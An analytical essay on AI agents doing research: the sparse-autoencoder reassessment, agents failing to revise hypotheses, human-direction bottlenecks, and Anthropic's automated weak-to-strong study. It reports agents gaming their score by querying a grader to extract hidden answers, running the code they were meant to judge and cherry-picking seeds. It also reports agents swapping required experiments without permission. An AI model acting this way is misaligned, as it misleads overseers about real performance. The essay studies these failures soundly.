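Agents have so far shown little sign of revising a framework after their hypotheses fail. When results go against them, they usually try a narrower hypothesis or add a caveat. In the most detailed study of agents working on open research questions, they kept the same basic approach for days while their own reviewers repeatedly rejected the work. Human researchers have been slow too. They took about a year and a half to reconsider sparse autoencoders in interpretability, and they still disagree about what went wrong.

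### What a failed test rules out

A researcher can reject a hypothesis and keep the framework behind it. For example, a team looking for the feature that represents English in a model can rule out one feature and test the next. To change the framework, the team has to give up the assumption that English has its own feature. Its list of candidates then becomes useless, and it needs a different kind of question, such as whether the model treats English as a default and represents only departures from it.

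A failed test doesn't show which of these the team should do. In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that nobody can test a physical hypothesis by itself, because every prediction also relies on assumptions about the instruments and the rest of the theory. The philosopher W. V. Quine later extended this to all knowledge and argued that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their other beliefs. Suppose that a hypothesis H and two assumptions, A₁ and A₂, together imply a result R. If R doesn't happen, then

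not H, or not A₁, or not A₂

and logic alone can't settle which.

An agent can easily misdiagnose a failure. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* describes an agent that mistook a directory for a file while simulating atoms. When the program reported lost atoms, the agent blamed the heating rate. It encountered three errors without revising any of its six hypotheses.

A single failure is a weak reason to abandon a framework, so researchers need a way to judge a series of failures. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed one around 1970. On his account, a research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members protect, and a belt of minor assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. These adjustments are reasonable as long as they lead to new predictions and some of those come true. If they only explain away known failures, the programme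 is degenerating.

Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* uses the ether as an example. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travelled through this invisible medium, but in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Hendrik Lorentz defended the ether by proposing that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein's 1905 theory explained the known results about equally well without the ether. Physicists came to prefer his theory because it led to further discoveries, such as the equivalence of mass and energy.

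Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating research programme, because such a programme can recover. His rule therefore would not have required a physicist in 1890 to give up on the ether.

### What researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would find

The SAE programme began to grow quickly in September 2023, when Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues reported that SAEs found readable features in language models. It was based on the assumptions that models represent concepts as directions in their activations, that they use far more directions than the activations have dimensions, and that only a few directions are active at once. If so, an SAE might find the directions the model uses.

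Many researchers hoped to find canonical units, a single correct set of features from which everything in the model is built. With a complete list, somebody could in principle check a model for every dangerous concept, including ones nobody had thought to look for. By 2024, researchers had extracted features related to deception and security holes in code from a commercial model, and Google DeepMind had released a large public collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for its Gemma 2 models.

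Some evidence against canonical units came from the dictionaries themselves. A larger dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones, and two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features. Early in 2025, Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues showed that they could break features down further. For example, they split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A specialised feature can also activate in place of a broader one. A Portuguese feature might not activate on a common greeting because a feature for that greeting already covers it, so its inactivity wouldn't mean that the text isn't Portuguese.

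None of this forced researchers to abandon SAEs, because they could adjust the protective belt by changing the dictionary size, the penalty for using many features or the data. Some adjustments worked. For example, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of detail, seem to have reduced the problem of specialised features taking over.

### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether SAEs helped detect harmful requests, including ones hidden in jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into complying). This task can be described without mentioning interpretability.

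They trained classifiers on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. Their baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in the activations from labelled examples.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A classifier that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. It did worse on new prompts than the original probe, so the SAE was probably discarding relevant information.

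This result could mean that any of several assumptions was wrong. Smith and colleagues suggested that the model might represent harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts, in which case the SAE was working as intended. Or the model might have a single concept of harmful intent that the SAE failed to learn. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect SAE might not have won, because a classifier restricted to a few understandable concepts doesn't necessarily cope better with new prompts.

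Some invented numbers show why one failure settles so little. Suppose the SAE classifier would win only if three things were true:

- The model represents harmful intent as a feature (80% likely beforehand).
- SAEs find the features that a model uses (70%).
- A classifier restricted to a few such features copes better with new prompts (60%).

If the three assumptions are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%. The failed test lowers their probabilities to 70%, 55% and 40%. The assumption most doubtful beforehand drops the most, so people who already trusted SAEs will tend to blame the test.

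Failures on several different tasks are much more informative, because the tasks all rely on SAEs but differ in their other assumptions. If the other assumptions behind each test hold with a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, the probability that SAEs find the right features after n failures is

0.7 × 0.52ⁿ / (0.7 × 0.52ⁿ + 0.3)

This gives 55% after one failure, 39% after two, 25% after three and 15% after four.

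Smith and colleagues reasoned in roughly this way when they gave fundamental SAE research lower priority. They wrote that their own result wasn't enough to make them change direction, but that other groups had found similar problems with probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. Neel Nanda, one of the post's authors, added in his exchange with Marks that SAEs had many known defects and that their few successes on practical tasks seemed niche. The team kept SAEs as a tool and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

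### What triggered the reassessment

About 18 months passed between Cunningham and colleagues' paper and Google DeepMind's decision. This is only a rough estimate of how long the reassessment took, since some researchers had doubts much earlier and others still work on SAEs. Physicists took longer, with 18 years between Michelson and Morley's experiment and Einstein's theory, but they ended up with a replacement for the ether. Google DeepMind's team moved on to other projects without a new account of what a model's basic units are.

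Researchers reconsidered the framework after comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simple methods on tasks from outside it. Before that, they had mostly compared SAEs with each other, for instance on how well they rebuilt the model's activations with few features. A new design could do better on such a measure even if no SAE was finding the model's real features.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also compared SAEs with strong baselines in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found no consistent advantage in probing. They had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they wrote that promising results had repeatedly misled them at first, but the improvements disappeared when they tried hard to find a good baseline.

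Agents could probably run most of these experiments today, since training a probe is routine, but a pipeline would be less likely to start them. Somebody had to suspect that the whole line of work wasn't producing useful results and then choose a test it could fail. That decision probably prevented more wasted work than any one improvement to SAEs.

### Where the method stands in 2026

The evidence for one of these failures now looks weaker. AxBench, a steering benchmark from January 2025, found that even simple baselines beat SAEs, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?*. AxBench used feature labels written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. With these changes, SAE steering performed almost as well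 as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights.

So AxBench's poor result for SAEs came partly from how people had labelled, chosen and used the features. In the invented calculation, removing one of four failures raises the probability that SAEs find the right features from 15% to 25%. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so they showed that some features steer well, not that an SAE has a good feature for every concept somebody might want. According to the paper's full title, SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but telling the model what to write about still worked better.

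Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and argue that many disagreements arise because researchers are asking different questions. A feature can be easy to describe, or useful for steering, without being something the model uses in its own computation. The survey also covers a comparison relevant to the Portuguese example. When researchers tried to control a model's output language, adding the average difference in activations between languages scored 84.5, while a similar method using SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the comparison doesn't show whether the SAE features caused the lower score.

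The benchmarks may also be at fault. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard set of SAE tests. On two of them, scores could fall as an SAE received more training. Only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish four similar designs. Researchers who chose a design based on the other measures might have been responding to noise.

Researchers can find out whether the method or the framework is at fault by testing SAEs on data for which the framework is true. *SynthSAEBench* does this with artificial activations built from known directions. If an SAE fails there, the cause can't be the assumption that models represent concepts as directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in another artificial test, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation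 in the activations. SAE failures on real models are therefore mainly evidence against SAEs, and models may still represent concepts as directions.

The search for canonical units looks like a degenerating programme by Lakatos's standard. Several researchers who still find SAEs useful now claim only that SAEs are a good way to generate hypotheses, much like a clustering algorithm. The method has done better as a practical tool. SAEs helped Smith and colleagues discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, although simpler methods might also have revealed this.

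### Six days with an open question

In the SAE case, researchers revised a framework over many months. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on open-ended work with "shadow evaluations". The researchers gave an agent the main question from each of two papers and asked each paper's authors to review the result. Neither paper had been published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

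One question, which is close to interpretability, is whether researchers can break a model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other is how to detect, partly from the model's internals, when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls and further credit for experiments. The agents could delegate work, search the web and ask AI reviewers for comments. The original authors scored the finished papers as they would for a major conference, on a scale from 1 to 6. The paper on personality got a 2 and the other got a 1, both clear rejections.

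The agents did all the engineering, and the original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. According to the logs, the problems began when the agents tested these hypotheses. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within about ten hours, after experiments on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets.

The agent working on personality had planned around 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it wrote a paper arguing that the model's internals offered no advantage instead of looking for a seventh approach. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

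The agents blamed their hypotheses after weak tests, even though the data were at least as likely to be at fault. The molecular biologists in Dunbar's study, by contrast, usually blamed their method first.

An AI reviewer assessed the agents' drafts over about fifteen rounds and never accepted one. It raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their conclusions. They could have started over by launching a new agent that knew nothing about the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

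The agents did respond to evidence by correcting individual claims, but they never rethought the project. When a rival method overturned the main claim of the personality paper, the agent accepted the result. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents misrepresented their final results to get a better review.

A second system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did little better when it tried the question about tables with the same budget in OpenAI's own coding tool. It spent most of its money on one hypothesis after another and had little left for a proper test. It did find data with real changes over time or between settings, which Opus 4.8 had almost never used, but its paper still had no new contribution.

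### How much the two cases show

Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions themselves and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. But bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the scores were so low and the AI reviewers also rejected the drafts.

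The explanation for the failures is less certain. A software bug made one agent restart 14 times and the other five times, and each restart lost some of what the agent had been working on. The rules also required a paper and didn't let the agents report that the attempt had failed, which may have encouraged the negative result about tables. Stronger models were already available, although Anthropic had deliberately limited one of them on AI research.

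No human researchers attempted the same questions in six days. Kirgis and colleagues think a human researcher might have changed course much earlier. That is plausible, but the original authors had months, and someone with only six days might also have chosen a modest result over starting again.

*Into the Unknown* found similar behaviour in a larger sample of 64 submissions from nine agents, which had no time limit and could try each problem up to five times. The agents often recognised that they hadn't met a requirement, wrote this down and carried on. They also replaced required experiments with easier ones without permission. In these cases the agents should often have persisted with the original goal, so making agents quicker to give up wouldn't fully solve the problem.

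### Can developers train agents to backtrack?

Asimov Press argues that today's AI favours work inside existing frameworks and could lead to "hypernormal science", in which predictions keep improving while researchers get worse at asking new kinds of question. Most machine-learning systems learn to predict data that people have already divided into categories. In the nineteenth century, William Farr mapped cholera deaths in London and found them more common at low elevations. He blamed bad air, but those districts were also closer to the contaminated Thames. A system trained on his records might have predicted deaths better than he did and still missed the cause.

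This argument is good for systems that only fit a fixed dataset, but weaker for agents, which can collect new data and read about other fields. Farr was human, so his mistake is hardly evidence that people revise their frameworks more easily than agents do.

A closer example comes from the SAE programme. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how a researcher left Claude to work overnight on an artificial SAE benchmark. Claude's score for detecting which features were active rose from 0.88 to 0.95, and with occasional human help it reached 0.97 within another day. Claude found a useful algorithm in a 2010 paper the researcher had never heard of. Bussmann reported that a different group of Claude agents had reached 0.989 by another method.

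*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* is impressive, but it couldn't have revealed whether SAEs rest on a false assumption, because its artificial data satisfy that assumption. The gains also may not carry over to real models. In comments on the work, the researcher suspected that many of the high scores came from over-optimising for one set of artificial data. Agents that can make a method look better overnight could prolong the use of a poor framework unless somebody keeps comparing it with methods outside that framework.

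Agents may fail to revise a framework only because they haven't learned to backtrack yet. The shadow evaluations give this some support, because the AI reviewers noticed problems that the agents failed to fix. If AI can recognise bad research better than it can avoid producing it, developers could use its verdicts as a training signal. But both papers deserved rejection, so the reviewers might have rejected good papers too. Opus 4.8 still made the same basic mistakes when it reasoned for longer, although its papers improved. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by members of the same team, leaves open how quickly targeted training could overcome these limits.

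Better tools might help without any training. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, agents explicitly revised their beliefs once a protocol required it. But every hypothesis that an agent initially considered more than 70% likely ended up supported. The agents may have judged those hypotheses well, or they may have struggled to give up ones they favoured.

Other systems consider several explanations at once. *EvoSCM* (2026) maintains a set of competing causal models, which can include hidden causes, and revises them as evidence arrives. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) updates an agent's beliefs about the hypotheses on its list and separately looks for promising directions that aren't on the list. That search matters because, if every hypothesis on the list is wrong, better updating only moves confidence from one wrong hypothesis to another.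 Even then, an agent may search only for the kind of explanation it already has. For example, the invented team's agent could add a thousand more candidates for the English feature without changing its framework.

Backtracking will probably improve with training, because developers can build many tasks in which the obvious approach fails and another one works. Learning to replace a framework is harder, because there are few examples to learn from and it can take years to find out whether a new framework was better. That delay would also complicate any reward meant to favour new frameworks.

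Researchers could at least test whether agents notice that a framework is wrong. They could build some artificial models that represent concepts as directions and others that don't, give an agent the usual SAE tools without telling it which kind of model it has, and see whether it questions the tools. Nobody seems to have tried this.

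## How far does a human director cap the output of a pipeline?

A human director limits how many separate decisions a pipeline can act on. If people still do 5% of the work on every project, even infinitely fast agents can make a project only 20 times faster. But the limit is looser than it first seems, because one decision can start many projects and several people can direct at once. Each workaround has drawbacks, and nobody seems to have measured how high the limit is in interpretability research.

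### Amdahl's law with people as the slow part

Blekhman used Amdahl's law to show that a project saves little time if only hypothesis generation gets faster. A pipeline with a human director has the reverse problem, because everything except direction gets faster.

Suppose a project used to take one unit of time. People keep a share h of the work, which takes as long as before. Agents do the remaining 1 − h and work k times faster, so their part takes (1 − h)/k. The whole project now takes h + (1 − h)/k, which gives

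speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

As k grows, the agents' part shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/h.

| Share kept by people (h) | Agents 10 times faster | Agents 100 times faster | Limit (1/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

In the invented project on English, choosing the question and framework took 20 of the 400 hours, or 5%. If people also did the 60 hours of checking, their share would rise to 20%, and the maximum speedup would fall from 20 times to 5 times. That team would gain far more from handing the checking to agents than from getting faster agents.

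Anthropic made its remark about direction in reply to the objection that people still choose the problems, and that this is the part of research that matters most. It said AI progress would keep compounding even if Claude never acquired good research taste, because people could concentrate on "the single-digit fraction of work that is direction-setting" and each steer far more work.

Anthropic did not publish a measurement behind "single-digit". The speed-up is limited to 100 times if people keep 1% of the work, but to about 11 times if they keep 9%. If that share stays fixed, the speed-up eventually levels off. Gains compound only if people's share keeps falling or each human decision covers more and more work.

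Direction probably wasn't the main limit at Anthropic in spring 2026, though. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. If direction took 5% of the work, a fourfold gain would mean everything else had become only 4.75 times faster. Some of that other work was still slow, and Anthropic reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck.

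### One director and a queue of agents

Amdahl's law describes one project at a time, but a director can start a second project while an agent works on the first. Suppose a project needs 2 hours of direction and then takes an agent 40 hours. Each agent's cycle is 42 hours, so the director can serve 42/2 = 21 agents per cycle, and a 22nd would only add to the queue.

If the agents become ten times faster, the cycle shrinks to 2 + 4 = 6 hours, so 3 agents are enough to keep the director busy. The director still starts one project every two hours, or 20 in a 40-hour week. The pipeline needs 18 fewer agents but produces no more than before. Letting agents work at night doesn't raise output either.

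Faster agents do increase output when a pipeline has too few of them. Five agents at the original speed would finish about 4.8 projects a week (40 × 5/42). If they became ten times faster, the pipeline would reach the director's limit of 20 projects a week, about four times the original output.

Twenty projects a week is optimistic, because this director does nothing except choose. The human reviewers in Bai and colleagues' study needed 2.2 hours per project. A director who also reviewed at that rate would spend 4.2 hours on each project and finish fewer than ten a week.

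A director also can't be both fully busy and quick to answer. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, requests arrive at random and vary a good deal in length, and the average wait is

wait = average time per request × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the director is busy. With two-hour requests, the wait is 2 hours if the director is busy half the time, 18 hours at 90% and 38 hours at 95%. This matters most for open-ended research, where an agent may need a decision halfway through. An agent that does its part in 4 hours and then waits 18 for an answer isn't a fast agent in any useful sense.

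### Getting past twenty projects a week

The value of a pipeline's output is a product of three factors:

value per hour = decisions per hour × projects per decision × value per project

The director in the example makes one decision every two hours, and each decision starts one project. If projects are worth 100 points on average, the pipeline produces 50 points an hour. A team can raise the rate of decisions, the number of projects each decision starts, or the average value of a project, but raising one often lowers another.

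Hiring more directors is the most obvious way to get more decisions, but it works only if the new directors are good. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticises standard economic models of research for implying that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Directors who don't talk to each other may pick the same obvious questions, but talking takes time away from making decisions.

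A team can also start more projects with each decision. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, people defined success once for 20 searches. But projects that come from the same decision tend to overlap. If each were worth 80% of the one before, ten would be worth about 4.5 times as much as the first, and no number would be worth more than five times as much. The projects also share any mistake in the original decision. If models have no separate features for individual languages, a decision to search for 20 such features wastes 20 projects.

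The director could instead spend less time on each choice. How much value this loses depends on how quickly the returns to thinking diminish. Take the earlier example of choosing the best of ten questions, where a judge who ranked 60% of pairs correctly (a correlation of r = 0.31 with true value) got an average of 114 points. Suppose a director reaches that accuracy in one hour, and each extra hour works like another independent opinion of the same quality. The average of n such opinions has a correlation with true value of

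rₙ = r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r²))

The table shows what this does to a week's output, depending on what it costs to run and check a project.

| Hours per choice | Projects per week | Average value | Weekly value if a project costs 50 | Weekly value if a project costs 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 114 | 2,560 | −240 |
| 2 | 20 | 119 | 1,380 | −20 |
| 4 | 10 | 125 | 750 | 50 |
| 8 | 5 | 131 | 405 | 55 |

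Each doubling of the time the director spends deciding adds only five or six points per project. If projects are cheap, the director should decide quickly and start many of them. If a typical project costs more than it is worth, only carefully chosen projects are worth running. These numbers are invented, and real returns probably diminish faster because the second hour of thought is rarely independent of the first. I still expect cheap agents to lead directors to decide quickly, which is sensible only if checking becomes cheap too.

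### Karpathy's case for leaving the loop

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, argued in March 2026 that each decision a researcher makes should start as many experiments as possible. He had spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand. An agent then worked on it for one night and found adjustments he had missed, including some that affect each other. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he concluded that "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck", at least where an objective metric exists. He also thinks researchers at the big AI companies trust their intuition too much.

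Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, describes a two-day run in which an agent tried 700 experiments and found 20 changes that together made the training of a somewhat larger model 11% faster. The agent had one file it could edit, one metric to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. The low success rate hardly mattered, because each experiment was quick to run and the agent could use the metric to discard failures. Karpathy claimed that a swarm of agents could do the same for any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, with people contributing "(optionally)" at the edges.

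Some critics said this was much like AutoML, an older family of methods for tuning models automatically. Karpathy answered that his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. That is a real difference, but both approaches need somebody to choose the metric first. The training code was only 630 lines long, and Karpathy admitted that the method would be much more complicated at the scale of a leading model.

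He doesn't extend the argument to every area, and he expects weaker progress in those that feel "softer", where results are harder to measure. For questions without a metric, such as why English behaves differently, the director's time is still the limit.

### The human share doesn't stay fixed

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed split between the two kinds of work, as *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) notes in a discussion of computer hardware. In research, the split can move in either direction.

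Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, gives a reason to expect that people's work will grow along with the agents' work:

human effort = (ν + c₁ + c₂ + c₃) × E

E is the number of decisions in a task, and ν is the share that the agent can't predict from what it already knows, so a person has to specify them. The other terms are the effort per decision of checking results, correcting errors and dividing up the work. Doubling the amount of work then doubles the human effort, however good the agents are.

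Better agents reduce the human effort per decision. In Liang's simulation with ν at 30%, a person spent 0.84 units of effort per decision with an ordinary agent and 0.36 with a much better one. But 0.30 of that 0.36 was specification, so further improvements to the agent could save at most 0.06 units unless they also lowered ν. Liang acknowledges that the simulation only works out the consequences of its assumptions.

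The weakest assumption is that ν stays the same during a task. An agent that learned what the director wanted as it worked would need fewer and fewer instructions, and Liang considers this the most likely way for the framework to fail. One high-level instruction can also settle many smaller decisions.

Greater reliability could reduce the number of check-ins by more than Liang's emphasis on linear growth suggests. If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, an agent can take 22 steps before the chance that it has made a mistake rises above 20%. At 99.9% it can take 223. A director who checked in at those intervals would interrupt a 1,000-step project about 45 times at 99% reliability and four or five times at 99.9%. This assumes that the director notices the mistakes.

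Other changes increase the human share. Faster agents produce more for people to judge, and Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more new ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue. In *AI-integrated research; a novel tradeoff and partial solution (part 1 of n)*, Fletcher describes the same problem in his own research, and says he now also has to check AI results for unfamiliar kinds of error. He is considering having research assistants do the checking instead of training them as co-authors, and concedes that this would be bad for them. It might also reduce the supply of directors, since people presumably learn to choose questions by doing research.

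Directors also get tired. Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*, reports that Karpathy said he was in a "state of psychosis" over what agents make possible. An Anthropic employee wrote of days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are anecdotes, but they suggest that a director's fortieth decision of the week may be worse than the first. A director who has lost track of the work has also lost much of the knowledge that made their decisions useful.

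### Economic models of the tasks that remain

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. The first two correspond to 1 − h and k in Amdahl's law, which has no term for the third because it treats every bottleneck as absolute.

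Tadepalli's model includes all three. If AI labour is unlimited, the most research that a staff of L people can produce is

ceiling = L × h^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how well extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage of work on others. At σ = 0 the extra work doesn't help, and the ceiling is L/h, the same limit as in Amdahl's law. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what the staff could produce without AI.

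| σ | People keep 30% of tasks | People keep 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 400 |
| 0.61 (Tadepalli's baseline) | 22 | about 2,170 |

A real pipeline would stay well below the highest of these ceilings. With AI labour equal to 100 times the human staff and 5% of tasks left to people, Tadepalli's formula gives about 91 times the original output at σ = 0.61 and 20 times at σ = 0. The difference comes entirely from whether more experiments can make up for less direction.

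The baseline of 0.61 comes from a model of AI automation across the whole economy, and Tadepalli allows for values from 0 to 0.83. For interpretability, the right value probably depends on the question. Karpathy's agent could make up for poor guesses by running hundreds of quick experiments, but more experiments would do little for a team whose framework is wrong.

Tadepalli also expects the human share to shrink. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In Tadepalli's baseline, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the work that people still do. A human share of 5% would fall to 2% after one doubling, which would raise the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law from 20 to 50 times.

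This estimate assumes that AI can do any short enough task, which is doubtful for directing research. A researcher can presumably compare two short proposals in minutes, yet most models did about as well as chance on such comparisons in TASTE. A longer time horizon on software tasks also doesn't speed up feedback on the choice of research question.

Tadepalli mainly asks whether AI research could keep accelerating without more people or computing power. It did in 49% of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. The tasks left to people were the only obstacle in 7%, while slow growth in the efficiency of AI labour was the only obstacle in 37%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. If directing research is hard to automate for reasons other than how long it takes, the 7% is too low.

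Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask a similar question and list agents' "lack of taste" as a possible reason for a shortage of human labour. They also describe how progress could speed up and then stall. Suppose that overall efficiency A depends on two parts whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If AI improves only the second part, A rises quickly at first but can never exceed A₁. This is Amdahl's law again, with the part AI doesn't improve setting the limit.

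Their rough calculation suggests that such an acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining. For that, research productivity would have to rise by at least 15% for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what models can do. They estimate that it rises by about 9%, based on Anthropic's self-reported fourfold gain over 16 points, which they think is probably overstated. They also expect the 9% figure to be rising. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming.

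None of this shows how much research taste limits progress, because Cunningham and colleagues leave modelling taste to future work. The hours people contribute may not be the best measure of that limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that AI can drive most of its own improvement while people still participate substantially, as long as somebody evaluates and integrates its contributions efficiently. By that reasoning, a director who replies within an hour could limit a pipeline less than one who does half as much work but takes a week to reply.

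Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress on tasks that are easy to verify. Agents could similarly improve interpretability methods quickly, while nobody examines whether those methods find a model's real features until a person takes up the question.

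## Can a score take the director's place?

A score can replace many of a director's decisions, but somebody has to design it, and that is hard to do well. In two Anthropic studies from 2026, agents worked for days at a time on problems with a numerical measure of success, choosing their own hypotheses. The agents beat human researchers in both studies, although neither comparison was quite fair. They also found ways to raise their scores that the designers hadn't foreseen. Interpretability has no comparable score yet. A 2025 proposal describes one, but it would need agents that can handle much longer tasks than finding a Portuguese feature.

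### Nine agents and a gap to close

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. People could face a version of this problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong model had 4 billion parameters and the weak one 0.5 billion. The models' main task was to pick the better of two chat replies.

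The score was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model, and C is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct answers. If W, S and C were 60%, 75% and 80%, the method would have recovered 15 of the 20 points between W and C, for a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Nobody gave them a procedure to follow. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum, and a server returned the PGR of each attempt.

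These numbers make the agents' advantage look larger than it was. The two people only tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent their own. The agents also had more time than the two people, who together would have put in 112 hours by working eight hours a day for a week. And the agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test questions.

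The best method did carry over to other tasks, though. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse.

### Vague directions and detailed ideas

Each of the nine agents had received a different, deliberately vague starting point. One was told to try interpretability tools, for example, and another to consider giving some training examples more weight. Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine agents without starting points, which reached almost three times the human baseline, or a PGR somewhat below 0.69. The starting points therefore seem to have raised PGR by about 0.3, although some of the difference may be luck, since there was only one team of each kind.

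The hints probably helped by keeping the agents apart. Claude sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods, and the researchers measured variety by Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. H is 3.17 bits if nine agents work on nine different families, and 0.99 bits if five work on one family and four on another. The agents with starting points stayed spread out, while those without them soon gathered around a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers.

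More detailed guidance made the agents do worse. In some development runs, they made much less progress when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many of the ideas were variations on self-training, and many others sounded sensible but failed in practice. Agents that had committed to such an idea kept using computing power on it instead of reacting to the first bad result. Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing than with no workflow. These findings come from development logs, not a full-scale comparison. Claude also wrote the ideas, so the findings don't show that detailed ideas from people would do harm.

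### What the agents did to the score

The agents found several ways to cheat, and none of the researchers had predicted them. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model and chose that answer. On code, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and checked which ones worked. Agents also trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation.

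In the cleverest trick, agents extracted hidden answers from the server, which returned only one score for the whole test. An agent changed one answer, resubmitted the test and checked whether the score rose, which would mean the new answer was correct. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks. Telling an agent what the score is for may not help much either. In a separate informal test, Claude was told that its true goal was performance on a hidden test set, but its last 13 submissions were the same algorithm with different random seeds. The instructions required 20 submissions, which probably encouraged this.

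One of the agents' methods also failed on a commercial model. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, within the range of noise. The method they used had reached 0.78 earlier, while another had reached 0.97. The researchers suspect they measured the model's preferences too crudely. They may be right, but they also observed that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

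### Thirty ideas from human researchers

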